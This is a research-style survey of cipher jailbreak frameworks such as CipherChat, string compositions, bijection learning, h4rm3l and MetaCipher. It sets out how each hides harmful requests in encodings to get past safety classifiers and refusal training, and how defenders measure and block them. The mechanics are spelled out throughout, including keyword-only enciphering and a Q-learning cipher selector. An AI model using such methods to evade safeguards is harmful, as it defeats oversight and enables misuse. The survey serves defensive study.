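# Cipher-based jailbreak frameworks and whether AI defences can keep pace with them

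## Cipher jailbreaks and the safeguards they must pass

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The models concerned are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A cipher jailbreak hides the forbidden request in an encoding. The model under attack, called the target model, can decode the request, but the safeguards around the model may not recognise it. Researchers have built such attacks into modular frameworks, software in which the cipher is a replaceable part, so an attacker whose cipher stops working can replace it without changing the rest.

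Developers define "jailbreak" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get around the model's training to refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies the word to any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The broader definition suits ciphers better because an enciphered request usually has to get past several safeguards.

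Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines these as prompting approaches that reliably work on the vast majority of queries in a domain, though other studies use different thresholds. Ciphers are natural candidates for universal jailbreaks because an encoding that works on one sentence can be applied to any other.

### What counts as a cipher

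A cipher, in this literature, is any reversible way of rewriting text, whether or not it is secret. Formally it is a pair of functions, encode and decode, such that decode(encode(x)) = x for every text x. Base64, a standard way of packing computer data into printable characters, qualifies although its rules are public. A paraphrase does not, because no function recovers the original wording from it. Here is the sentence "the soup is hot" under three ciphers:

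| Cipher | Result | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shift by three | wkh vrxs lv krw | Each letter moves three places along the alphabet |
| Base64 | dGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgaG90 | The bits of the text, taken six at a time, each become one of 64 characters |
| Word reversal | hot is soup the | The words stay whole and their order flips |

A letter shift hides the words but keeps their lengths. Base64 hides the word boundaries too, but word reversal hides almost nothing from a filter that looks for particular words. A shift has only 25 settings, few enough for a defender to check one by one. If any letter may stand for any other, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets, too many to list.

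### The path of a request

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the path of a prompt P as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The inner filter inspects the prompt, the model answers, and the outer filter inspects the answer. They count an attack as successful only if neither filter flags it and the answer still serves the harmful goal. Developers usually monitor accounts as well. Stacking imperfect safeguards in this way is called defence in depth, and the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting it.

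The filters are safety classifiers, which are separate systems, often smaller language models, that read inputs, outputs or both and block harmful exchanges. An input classifier receives both the enciphered text and the attacker's accompanying instructions, so it can respond to the content, if it can decode it, or to signs that someone is using a code. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's input classifier partly to block prompts that try to set up coded communication.

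Xin and colleagues' results for CodeChameleon show how much this choice matters. The attack presents the request as a programming task and includes a decryption function. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of the enciphered prompts, while PromptGuard, which Meta trained specifically to detect jailbreak prompts, flagged nearly all of them.

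*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings. On genuine ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 requests in 100. The classifiers may have failed to recover the content, or they may have recovered it and passed it anyway. More training on verdicts could fix only the second problem. To tell the two apart, the researchers fitted a simple detector of harmful content to each classifier's internal activity on plain text, then applied it unchanged to the activity on encoded text.

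The detector gave no reliable signal for ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues record the cause as unmeasured. They did find the second fault with a much lighter disguise, text with invisible characters between the letters. The content was recoverable inside the two classifiers in 8 and 7 of the 100 cases they let through. It is still plausible that the classifiers missed many of the ciphers because they could not decode them, since the general models they derive from could restate the text in only 7 and 5 of the 19 encodings. Both classifiers are small, though, and frontier developers use stronger ones.

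The next safeguard is the target model itself, which safety training teaches to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The model must recover the meaning of an encoded request to give the attacker a useful answer, so it should be the layer best placed to refuse. It often complies anyway, because refusal behaviour learned on ordinary language does not always carry over to encoded text.

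The output classifier then checks the answer. Anthropic's version scores the text token by token (a word or a fragment of one) and stops the reply once the score crosses a threshold. The cipher doesn't help the attacker at this stage if the reply is in plain language, so many attacks have the model encipher its answer as well.

Some enciphered answers can be understood on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give Base64 as an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Other enciphered answers can be understood only alongside the prompt. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless the classifier also has the message in which the attacker made the flavourings code names for chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt.

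Account monitoring works over a longer period. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside refusals and classifiers, and describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI called a layer of this kind actor-level enforcement. Monitoring does not make a single enciphered message easier to read, but an account that sends a long run of odd encodings, many of them blocked, may stand out even if nobody can decode the one that got through.

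### Why very easy and very hard ciphers tend to fail

A cipher jailbreak works only if the target model can read the cipher and the safeguards don't react to it. Easy ciphers tend to trigger the safeguards, because whatever makes the text simple for the target to decode also makes it simple for a classifier. For example, Zhang and colleagues' two classifiers blocked most requests disguised with invisible characters, despite the lapses described above.

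A cipher jailbreak can also fail because the target model cannot decode the cipher. In 2025 this still happened with simple ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on letter shifts. On natural text with a shift of twelve, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a best exact-match score of 36%, and two Llama models scored zero. In another example, with a shift of three, a model drifted towards an English word and decoded "udnler" as "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

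Models have improved a great deal since, but harder ciphers still make their answers less accurate. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both how often jailbreaks evaded safeguards and how well Claude models performed under them. The weaker models failed mainly at decoding. With the more capable models, complex ciphers got past Anthropic's classifier in 52% to 92% of attempts but reduced accuracy on science questions by roughly a third, a loss known in the literature as the jailbreak tax. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study almost never got past the classifier. The evasion rates are based on only 25 harmful prompts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the trade-off between evasion and accuracy is clear enough.

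The attacker therefore benefits when the target model can decode ciphers that the classifier can't. This gap tends to persist because a classifier has to run on every exchange, so developers want it to use much less compute than the model it guards. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fairoze and co-workers that no filter running significantly faster than its model can separate adversarial from harmless prompts in every case.

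A classifier that blocked anything that looks enciphered would avoid the decoding problem, but it would also block harmless requests from programmers, who handle Base64 every day. Anthropic accepts some false positives in its cybersecurity classifiers, which it sets to block requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin.

### How researchers count successes

Studies usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which at least one reply is judged to give the forbidden help. They allow up to K attempts at each request and have a person, a word list or another model judge every reply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading. The rate counts goals reached rather than successful attempts, so an attack that fails 49 times and works on the fiftieth try scores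 the same as one that works at once.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had drawn 392 responses per request and the second had drawn one, so the comparison cannot establish which method is better. OpenAI handles this problem by reporting robustness for a given number of attempts, n, where its model passes only if it avoids unsafe help on all n.

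The choice of judge can affect an attack's score even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Translation works on the same idea as a cipher, though it is not strictly one. The attack scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that replies contained no refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether they were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A model may likewise decode an enciphered request, print it and stop, and a judge that only checks for refusal phrases could count that reply as a success.

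Nguyen and colleagues did not check the stricter judge against human labels, so 2.7% cannot be taken as the true rate either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. If α is 0.5, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 gives an expected measured rate of 60%, while one with 0.76 and 0.16 gives 46%, although both are right on 80% of replies. If a judge's errors shift in this way between two equally effective ciphers, one will appear stronger than the other.

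The layers a test includes also matter. OpenAI's jailbreak figures in the Astra system card cover the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production, and many academic tests have the same scope. Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tried. That is encouraging, but a service benefits only if it runs the right filter.

All of this assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can send queries and see replies but cannot see the model's internals. Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has little need of a cipher, because they can run the model on a private machine with no classifiers and no account to suspend, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, finds that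 misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are openly released.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

The question concerns hosted models and attackers with black-box access who can change ciphers at will. After a developer blocks one cipher, how hard is it to find another that meets both conditions, and who finds it first? Whether defences are "keeping pace" depends on which of three standards is used.

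The strictest standard is that no attack works, but Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. A narrower standard, that no universal jailbreak works, can be met for a time. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against its Claude Fable 5 model, though outside experts were still looking for one.

A second standard is that jailbreaks should take more effort to find over time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effort in hours of work by people whom Anthropic invited to attack its systems. The attackers found four jailbreaks that drew substantially detailed answers to every test question from a system with separate input and output classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, but only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. A single jailbreak is weak evidence of how much effort the exchange classifier demands. Hours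 of human work may also be the wrong measure once an adaptive attack, one tuned to a particular defence, can try ciphers automatically.

The third standard is that developers fix vulnerabilities before anyone uses them to cause harm. Anthropic states this as its aim for major jailbreaks, and OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme. A developer could then face a new jailbreak every week and still keep pace, if it learned of each one early enough and its fix also blocked similar ciphers, such as a letter shift of four when the reported shift was three.

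## CipherChat, string compositions and bijection learning: from one cipher to a general interface

Early cipher jailbreaks were single tricks that people shared online. In 2023, for example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted a jailbreak that involved talking to GPT-4 in Morse code. A developer could respond by training the next model to refuse harmful requests in Morse code. By the end of 2024, training against one cipher at a time no longer seemed enough, because researchers had written software that could produce new ciphers far faster than developers could train models to resist them.

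### Why safety training misses encoded text

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why such tricks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by asking for a reply that opens with an eager phrase. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model tends to answer. When the researchers replaced the eager phrase with "Hello!", the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests fell from 22% to 6%.

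Ciphers mostly exploit mismatched generalisation, the second explanation. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, covers an enormous range of text, from which large models learn encodings such as Base64. Safety training covers far fewer kinds of text. A model can therefore learn to decode and follow a Base64 request even if its training included no examples of refusing one.

This is a hypothesis, since developers do not publish their training data, but results from Wei and colleagues fit it. They tried 30 kinds of attack and labelled the replies by hand. When requests were encoded in Base64 alone, GPT-4 gave an on-topic harmful answer to 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 gave mostly unclear replies to ROT13, which shifts each letter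 by thirteen places, and the researchers suggested that GPT-5 might manage it. They expected each new ability to widen the range of inputs that safety training has to cover.

Attacks succeeded much more often when both the request and the reply were enciphered. With GPT-4, Base64 succeeded on 9% of requests when only the request was encoded and on 6% when only the reply was. The researchers infer that the opening words of a reply influence whether the model refuses, and that encoding those words weakens this influence.

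Combining several tricks worked better, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude 1.3. An attacker who could pick the best of 28 attacks for each request succeeded on all 32 requests with both models, and on at least 96% of a further 317. Claude 1.3 had refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it remained vulnerable to the others. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses their scheme to test whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed in combination.

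Under mismatched generalisation, though, a model could also refuse every request that falls outside its safety training instead of complying. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this among four small open models. They replaced ordinary letters with lookalike characters in both harmful and harmless requests. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both.

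A test that sent only the harmful requests would have scored that result as nearly perfect safety. Another of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, still distinguished the two kinds of request fairly well, refusing 91% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was almost the same as Llama's. The effect also depends on the encoding, since Llama could again partly distinguish the requests when the researchers used mathematical bold letters instead.

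### CipherChat makes the cipher a replaceable part

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat a month after Wei and colleagues' paper. A CipherChat prompt assigns the model a role, explains a cipher and shows a few enciphered examples of harmful exchanges. The software then enciphers the actual request, and when the model replies in the same cipher, a simple program decodes the reply. The user supplies the cipher as a pair of encode and decode functions with an explanation of the rule.

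The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 categories of harmful request, with 199 requests in each, in English and Chinese. They first checked whether the models could converse in cipher. When each letter was shifted by three, GPT-4 gave a natural and relevant reply to 94% of a sample of 50 requests, and GPT-3.5 to none. They then used GPT-4 to identify unsafe replies. With the most effective English encoding, an average of 72.1% of GPT-4's replies and 23.7% of GPT-3.5's were unsafe across all categories. In the crime category, which the researchers used for closer comparisons, neither model gave an unsafe reply to requests in plain English.

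This explains the paper's title, although one of its results is evidence against it. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of requests in one encoding, and none of those replies was unsafe. A model can therefore read a cipher without complying with harmful requests written in it.

The researchers also tested a variant, SelfCipher, in which the prompt mentions a code but everything, including the request and reply, is in ordinary language. It drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 to 70.9% of the English crime requests, about as many as the real ciphers did. Yuan and colleagues take this as a hint that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that the role and the harmful examples produced much of the effect. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, SelfCipher's rate fell to 1.0%. The same change cut the rate for one real encoding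 from 68.3% to 2.0%, but for another only from 73.4% to 25.6%, so the second encoding does seem to have had some effect of its own.

Later evidence also points to the prompt wrapped around the encoded text. In their study of lookalike letters, Zhang and colleagues put plain text inside the same prompt. On two of the four models, this wrapping accounted for most of the lost distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and on a third the altered characters did. Most published cipher tests compare a bare plain-text request with a wrapped, encoded one, so they cannot separate the two effects.

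Yuan and colleagues found that CipherChat did not work with new ciphers they made by assigning letters at random, even when the prompt contained more than ten examples. They concluded that the models relied on ciphers in their pretraining data. If that had stayed true, the usable ciphers would have been roughly those that people write about, a long list but one that a developer could work through.

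### Chains of familiar ciphers

Two ways around this limit came from Haize Labs in the autumn of 2024. The simpler one kept to familiar ciphers and applied several in a row. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, a workshop paper, writes a cipher's encoder as f and its decoder as the inverse, f⁻¹. If f₁ and f₂ both have inverses, then applying them in sequence gives a new cipher g(s) = f₂(f₁(s)), and undoing the steps in the opposite order decodes it:

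g⁻¹(g(s)) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₂(f₁(s)))) = f₁⁻¹(f₁(s)) = s

The same argument applies to a third step, or a tenth. Reversing the letters of each word in "the soup is hot" gives "eht puos si toh", and a letter shift of three then gives "hkw sxrv vl wrk". A program decodes this by shifting the letters back and then reversing each word. Nobody has to work out a decoding rule for the combination, because it follows from the rules for the two steps.

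Invertibility allows the software to do all this unattended. Each transformation in Huang's library has an encoder, a decoder and a short description, and the program joins these to build all three for a chain of transformations. In practice, Huang applies the invertibility rule a little loosely. Huang accepts changes of letter case, and one of his examples starts with translation into German, although translating a sentence back seldom restores its exact wording.

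His library holds 20 transformations. The number of possible chains is easy to work out:

| Length of chain | Repeats allowed | No repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 20 × 20 = 400 | 20 × 19 = 380 |
| Three | 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 | 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 |
| Up to three | 8,420 | 7,240 |

Some of these chains make no sense. For example, Base64 leaves no words to rearrange, so it has to come after any transformation that works on words. Huang gives no exact total but says thousands of valid chains remain.

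Not all of these combinations are distinct ciphers. A shift of three followed by a shift of thirteen is a shift of sixteen. Reversing the letters in each word and then the order of the words writes the whole sentence backwards, which is already one of the 20. The library also has three ciphers that replace each letter with another by a fixed rule, and chains of any length built from these can produce only 52 different alphabets, including the ordinary one. A defender who can undo any simple letter substitution can therefore undo all of these chains.

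Huang tested the method on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The software tried 25 random chains on each request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The success rate ranged from 83.8% to 91.2% across five Claude and GPT models. A single random chain did poorly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 7% chance would be enough to reach 83.8% over 25 attempts.

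Twenty-five random chains did about as well as trying each of the 20 single transformations once. Chaining therefore gave the attacker more ciphers without making a typical one more effective. Huang takes the strong result for the set of 20 as a sign that different ciphers exploit different weaknesses, and that each weakness might need its own defence. That may be right, but 20 attempts will usually succeed more often than one even if every cipher exploits the same weakness.

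The success rates are probably too high. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of the replies, and Huang and two co-authors had reported in a paper a month earlier that this kind of judge wrongly counts a high proportion of failed jailbreaks as successes.

### Teaching a model a cipher it has never seen

That earlier paper, *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024), took the approach that had failed for CipherChat. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from letters to other letters, groups of digits or fragments of words. The software picks a mapping at random and teaches it to the model in the prompt, using an explanation and a series of translated examples. In this process, called in-context learning, the model learns a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. The request follows in the new cipher. The software then decodes the reply, and a second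 model corrects spelling mistakes.

There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, one-to-one mappings from letters to letters. Mapping letters to two-digit numbers from 00 to 99 gives 100!/74! possibilities, or about 3 × 10⁵⁰.

Difficulty is adjustable, and this probably explains part of the difference from CipherChat's failed attempt. The main setting, which Huang and colleagues call dispersion, is the number of letters that do not map to themselves. At zero the text is plain English, and at 26 every letter changes. If t trades places with k, and o with e, the dispersion is four and "the soup is hot" becomes "kho seup is hek", which a patient reader could still make out. The number of alphabets with dispersion d is

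C(26, d) × D(d)

where C(26, d) counts the ways to choose which letters move and D(d) counts the ways to rearrange those letters so that none stays in place. For d = 2 there are only 325 alphabets. For d = 4 there are 134,550, and for d = 10 about 7 trillion. An attacker who picks an easier setting gives up most of the 26! and still has more than enough.

On HarmBench, bijection learning succeeded on between 59.1% and 86.3% of requests, depending on the model, with 20 to 40 attempts at each. People checked the replies that the automatic judge had marked as harmful and removed the false positives. The researchers also ran 11 older ciphers and counted a success if any of them worked, which gave between 15.3% and 39.7%. This comparison favours bijection learning, because it had two to four times as many attempts. But extra attempts cannot explain its lead on a smaller set of 50 requests, where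 it reached 94% against two Claude models with only six and nine attempts, while the 11 older ciphers together scored zero.

Most models responded similarly to changes in the mapping's difficulty. When the mapping was easy, the smaller models understood the request and refused it. As the mapping became harder, refusals fell and successes rose, until the models could no longer follow it and produced repetitive nonsense or empty replies. The attack was therefore most effective at an intermediate difficulty. More capable models could follow harder mappings, so the software could raise the difficulty to suit them. Google's Gemini models were an exception, since the attack kept improving as the mapping became easier.

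Huang and colleagues go further and argue that more capable models are more vulnerable. In a test on 35 requests with six attempts each, attacks did reach a higher peak success rate against the stronger model within a family. Their full HarmBench results only partly support the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable of the three Claude models, with an attack success rate of 86.3%, but the small Claude 3 Haiku was more vulnerable than the larger Opus. GPT-4o, at 59.1%, was less vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 64.1%, even though the attackers had slightly more attempts against GPT-4o. Capability clearly determines which ciphers an attacker can use, but whether it makes a model easier to jailbreak overall seems to depend on how well the developer has trained it to refuse.

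The paper also proposes "computational overload" as an alternative explanation to mismatched generalisation. On this account, a model working in an unfamiliar cipher has limited computation, and translating uses so much of it that the model gets worse at composing answers and recognising harmful content. Consistent with this, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell steadily as the mappings became harder. But a harder mapping also takes the text further from anything in safety training, so mismatched generalisation predicts the same drop in refusals. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model more time to reason about the same cipher, which should restore refusals if overload is the cause. If the cause is a gap in safety training, training on enciphered requests should restore them.

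Overload matters for defence because it bears on Wei and colleagues' call for safety-capability parity. Huang and colleagues put input and output guards around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each guard being a general model with instructions to flag unsafe content. Without guards the attack had succeeded on 73.8% of requests:

| Model used as guard | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
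| GPT-4o-mini | Down 9 percentage points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 percentage points | None |

Haiku stopped the attack only by blocking almost everything. Sonnet barely helped, even though it was exactly as capable as the model it protected, and it tripled the number of model calls. However, unlike dedicated safety classifiers, neither model had been trained as a guard.

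A retest of bijection learning on much weaker models gave more mixed results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested the attack at 36 settings on three small open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of 100 requests and the average setting on under 3%, but 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting. The best setting's score therefore overstates how well the attack usually works and understates how many requests are at risk from an attacker who tries every setting.

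On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, and every request succeeded under at least one of the 36 settings. But the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests were in plain English inside the bijection prompt. This is less surprising given that the Mistral-7B version in Zhang and colleagues' lookalike-letter study refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text. With every letter changed, the attack succeeded on at most 17% of requests. Much of the 81% evidently reflects weak safety training, and an attacker hardly needs a cipher against such a model.

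### Attacks as programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, August 2024) is the most general of these frameworks and the earliest of the 2024 group. It is a small programming language for jailbreaks, in which each attack is a program that turns a harmful request into an altered prompt. The program combines smaller functions that each change the text, drawn from a library that anyone can add to. Some functions are ciphers. Others translate the text, rephrase it persuasively or wrap it in a role-play, and a function may call another language model. The functions don't need to be reversible, because h4rm3l doesn't require the reply to be encoded.

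Because attacks are programs, software can write them. In each round, a language model reads 15 existing attacks and proposes 20 new ones. The system tests every valid proposal on five harmful requests and adds those that score above the average to the pool of examples. The most efficient version chooses its examples mainly by past success, with some randomness, especially in early rounds, to avoid settling too soon on one kind of attack.

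The searches produced 15,891 new attacks, of which Doumbouya and colleagues count 2,656 as successful. The second number is uncertain because an attack needed only two successes on five requests, an estimated success rate of 40%, to count. An attack that really works 20% of the time would pass this test about one time in four. The judge also made mistakes. In a sample with roughly equal numbers of refusals, harmful replies and unclear ones, 28% of the replies it called harmful were not.

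The researchers got firmer evidence by retesting the ten best attacks for each model on 50 requests. For all six models, the best new attack beat the best of 22 known ones by between 10 and 50 percentage points. The highest success rate was 94%, against GPT-4o. Attacks with more parts generally did better, as Wei and colleagues' results on combinations suggest, but an attack that worked well on one model often did badly on others.

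The automatic search relied heavily on the library of functions that people had built from known jailbreaks, at least with the language models of 2024. In one experiment, the researchers removed the specialised functions and left the search with two general-purpose ones, which could in principle express the same attacks. With the full library, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o averaged over 80% by the tenth round. Without it, they were still below 70% after 80 rounds.

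The search could send up to 100 harmful queries to the target in each round, and it needed more than 60 rounds, or roughly 6,000 queries, before its 20 best attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet averaged an 80% success rate. Anthropic noticed the harmful content and put extra filters on the researchers' account. Some attacks had scored 100% on samples of five requests during the search, but the best result against Claude 3 Sonnet in the later test was 44%. Part of that drop is probably because some attacks had done well on the small samples by luck. This is still an early case, from 2024, of account monitoring interrupting an automated attack, and there is no sign that anyone had to recognise the particular ciphers first.

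### What each design leaves open

All four frameworks allow an attacker to replace the cipher, but they differ in who has to come up with the new one.

| Framework | Source of a new cipher | Main limit in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| CipherChat | A person supplies the rule and explains it | The model had to know the cipher already |
| String compositions | Software chains parts from a library | Many chains overlap, and single attempts rarely work |
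| Bijection learning | Software draws a mapping at random | Prompts are very long, and weak models cannot follow |
| h4rm3l | A search writes programs from a library | It needs many queries and has to start again for each model |

If a developer blocks one cipher completely, a CipherChat user has to find another that the model knows. Blocking one of the 20 transformations in Huang's library still leaves 6,175 of the 7,240 chains without repeats, even if the safeguard catches every chain that includes it. In bijection learning, blocking one mapping has almost no effect, because the software was unlikely to use that mapping again.

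A single safeguard may be able to detect bijection attacks using any of the 26! possible ciphers, because the prompt keeps the same form whatever mapping the software draws. The safeguard would look for a long prompt that teaches the model a new alphabet, and would not have to know the alphabet. With ten teaching examples, the prompt runs to between 25,000 and 50,000 tokens, so twenty attempts at a single request would use half a million to a million tokens of input. String compositions have a similar weakness, because the software explains each chain to the model in stock descriptions. h4rm3l can vary the prompt around the cipher as well as the cipher itself, which makes it the hardest of the four to cover with one rule. However, it needs thousands of queries, and later frameworks such as MetaCipher are designed to need fewer by learning which ciphers to try.

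### The models in these tests have been replaced

None of the success rates from 2023 and 2024 describes a current commercial model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every Claude model in the original studies as retired, from Claude 1.3 in November 2024 to Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. The GPT-4 version behind the CipherChat results was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a forum post relaying an OpenAI email to developers. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in January 2027. GPT-5, which was still hypothetical when Wei and colleagues speculated about which models would learn ROT13, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

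Outside researchers therefore cannot rerun most of these experiments, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges. Small open models remain available, which helps explain why Maple and colleagues used them, but they are poor substitutes for a frontier model that can follow much harder ciphers. The techniques have outlasted the models they targeted. When Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks to run on newer Claude models in 2026, 19 of them used ciphers. Some came from the academic literature, but most came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

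## MetaCipher: a framework that learns which cipher to try

An attacker with many ciphers still has to decide which one to send. h4rm3l's search needed thousands of queries to find good attacks, and anyone who sends a hosted model that many harmful requests risks losing their account. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) designed *MetaCipher* to succeed within ten queries per request. It records how well each cipher has worked against a particular model and uses that record to choose the next one. They posted the work as a preprint in June 2025, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published a heavily revised version the following March (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

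The MetaCipher preprint describes the framework as "supporting arbitrary cipher families". A cipher family is a group of ciphers built on one principle, such as replacing letters or reordering them. If this description is accurate, an attacker can switch to another family when a developer blocks one entirely.

### The parts of the framework

Unlike CipherChat and string compositions, which encipher the whole request, MetaCipher enciphers only the words that make it harmful, so the target has less to decode and fewer chances to make a mistake. First, a language model acting as a keyword finder picks out those words. Another model sorts the request into a category, such as cybersecurity. The selector then takes a cipher from the pool, and the software enciphers the chosen words and sends the request.

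A judge, also a language model, sorts each reply into one of four classes: the target gave the forbidden help, gave an answer too general to be useful, refused, or misread the cipher and answered a different question. The search ends at the first success or after ten attempts. Until then, the selector uses each failure to choose another cipher, and after repeated failures the keyword finder also adds or removes a word. One general-purpose model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled the keyword finding, prompt writing and judging.

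The pool holds 21 ciphers in four families:

| Family | Ciphers | How it hides a word | What "soup" might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 9 | Replaces characters with other symbols | tpvq |
| Transposition | 8 | Reorders, adds or removes letters | puos |
| Book | 2 | Gives the word's position in a text | "line two, third word", with a menu attached |
| Concealment | 2 | Gives a clue to the word | "a hot dish eaten with a spoon" |

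These families are loosely defined. No function turns a clue back into a word, so the concealment ciphers are not strictly ciphers, and an assistant model has to write the clues. One of the two book ciphers only moves the word elsewhere in the prompt, in plain letters, where a filter that looks for particular words would still find it.

To add a cipher, a user needs a way to encipher words, a description that the target can follow, and a new entry in the selector's table. The user doesn't have to retrain a model or change the keyword finder or the judge, and doesn't need to write a decoder because the target does the decoding. The claim about arbitrary families is therefore fair as a description of the software, but the target may not be able to read a new cipher, and the selector starts with no record of how well it works. Chen and colleagues did not try blocking some of the ciphers and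 adding replacements, so the ease of replacement follows from the design but has not been measured.

### How the selector scores a cipher

The selector uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which software learns from rewards which actions to prefer. It keeps a table of values Q(S, a), where S is the combination of target model and request category, and a is a cipher. After each attempt, the judge's verdict sets the reward R: +1 for a success, 0.5 for an answer that is on topic but too general, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a misreading. A refusal scores higher than a misreading because it suggests that the target decoded the cipher.

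The selector draws the next cipher at random, with the odds weighted by value:

probability of a ∝ exp(Q(S, a) / 0.1)

MetaCipher is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one cipher over another if its value is 0.1 higher. Chen and colleagues also add 0.01 to every value at this step, for what they call slight optimism, but adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the odds.

After a failure, the selector updates the value of the cipher it used:

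Q(S, a) ← Q(S, a) + 0.5 × [R + 0.9 × max Q − Q(S, a)]

Here max Q is the highest value in the table for that situation, and 0.5 is the learning rate, which controls how far one result moves the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ciphers A, B and C have values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. Their chances of selection are then about 72%, 27% and 1%. If the selector draws A and the target refuses, A's new value is

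0.60 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.60] = 0.57

The selector also adjusts each of the other ciphers, b, in proportion to its similarity to A:

Q(S, b) ← Q(S, b) + 0.5 × Sim(A, b) × [R − Q(S, b)]

The similarity between two ciphers is the number of past requests on which both succeeded, divided by the number on which at least one did (the Jaccard index). It doesn't depend on how the ciphers work. If B's similarity to A is 0.8 and C's is 0.3, A's failure lowers B to 0.30 and C to 0.17. The software never repeats a cipher on the same request, so the next draw is between B and C. The similarity adjustment raises C's chance of being drawn from 5% to 21%, because C's record is less like A's than B's is.

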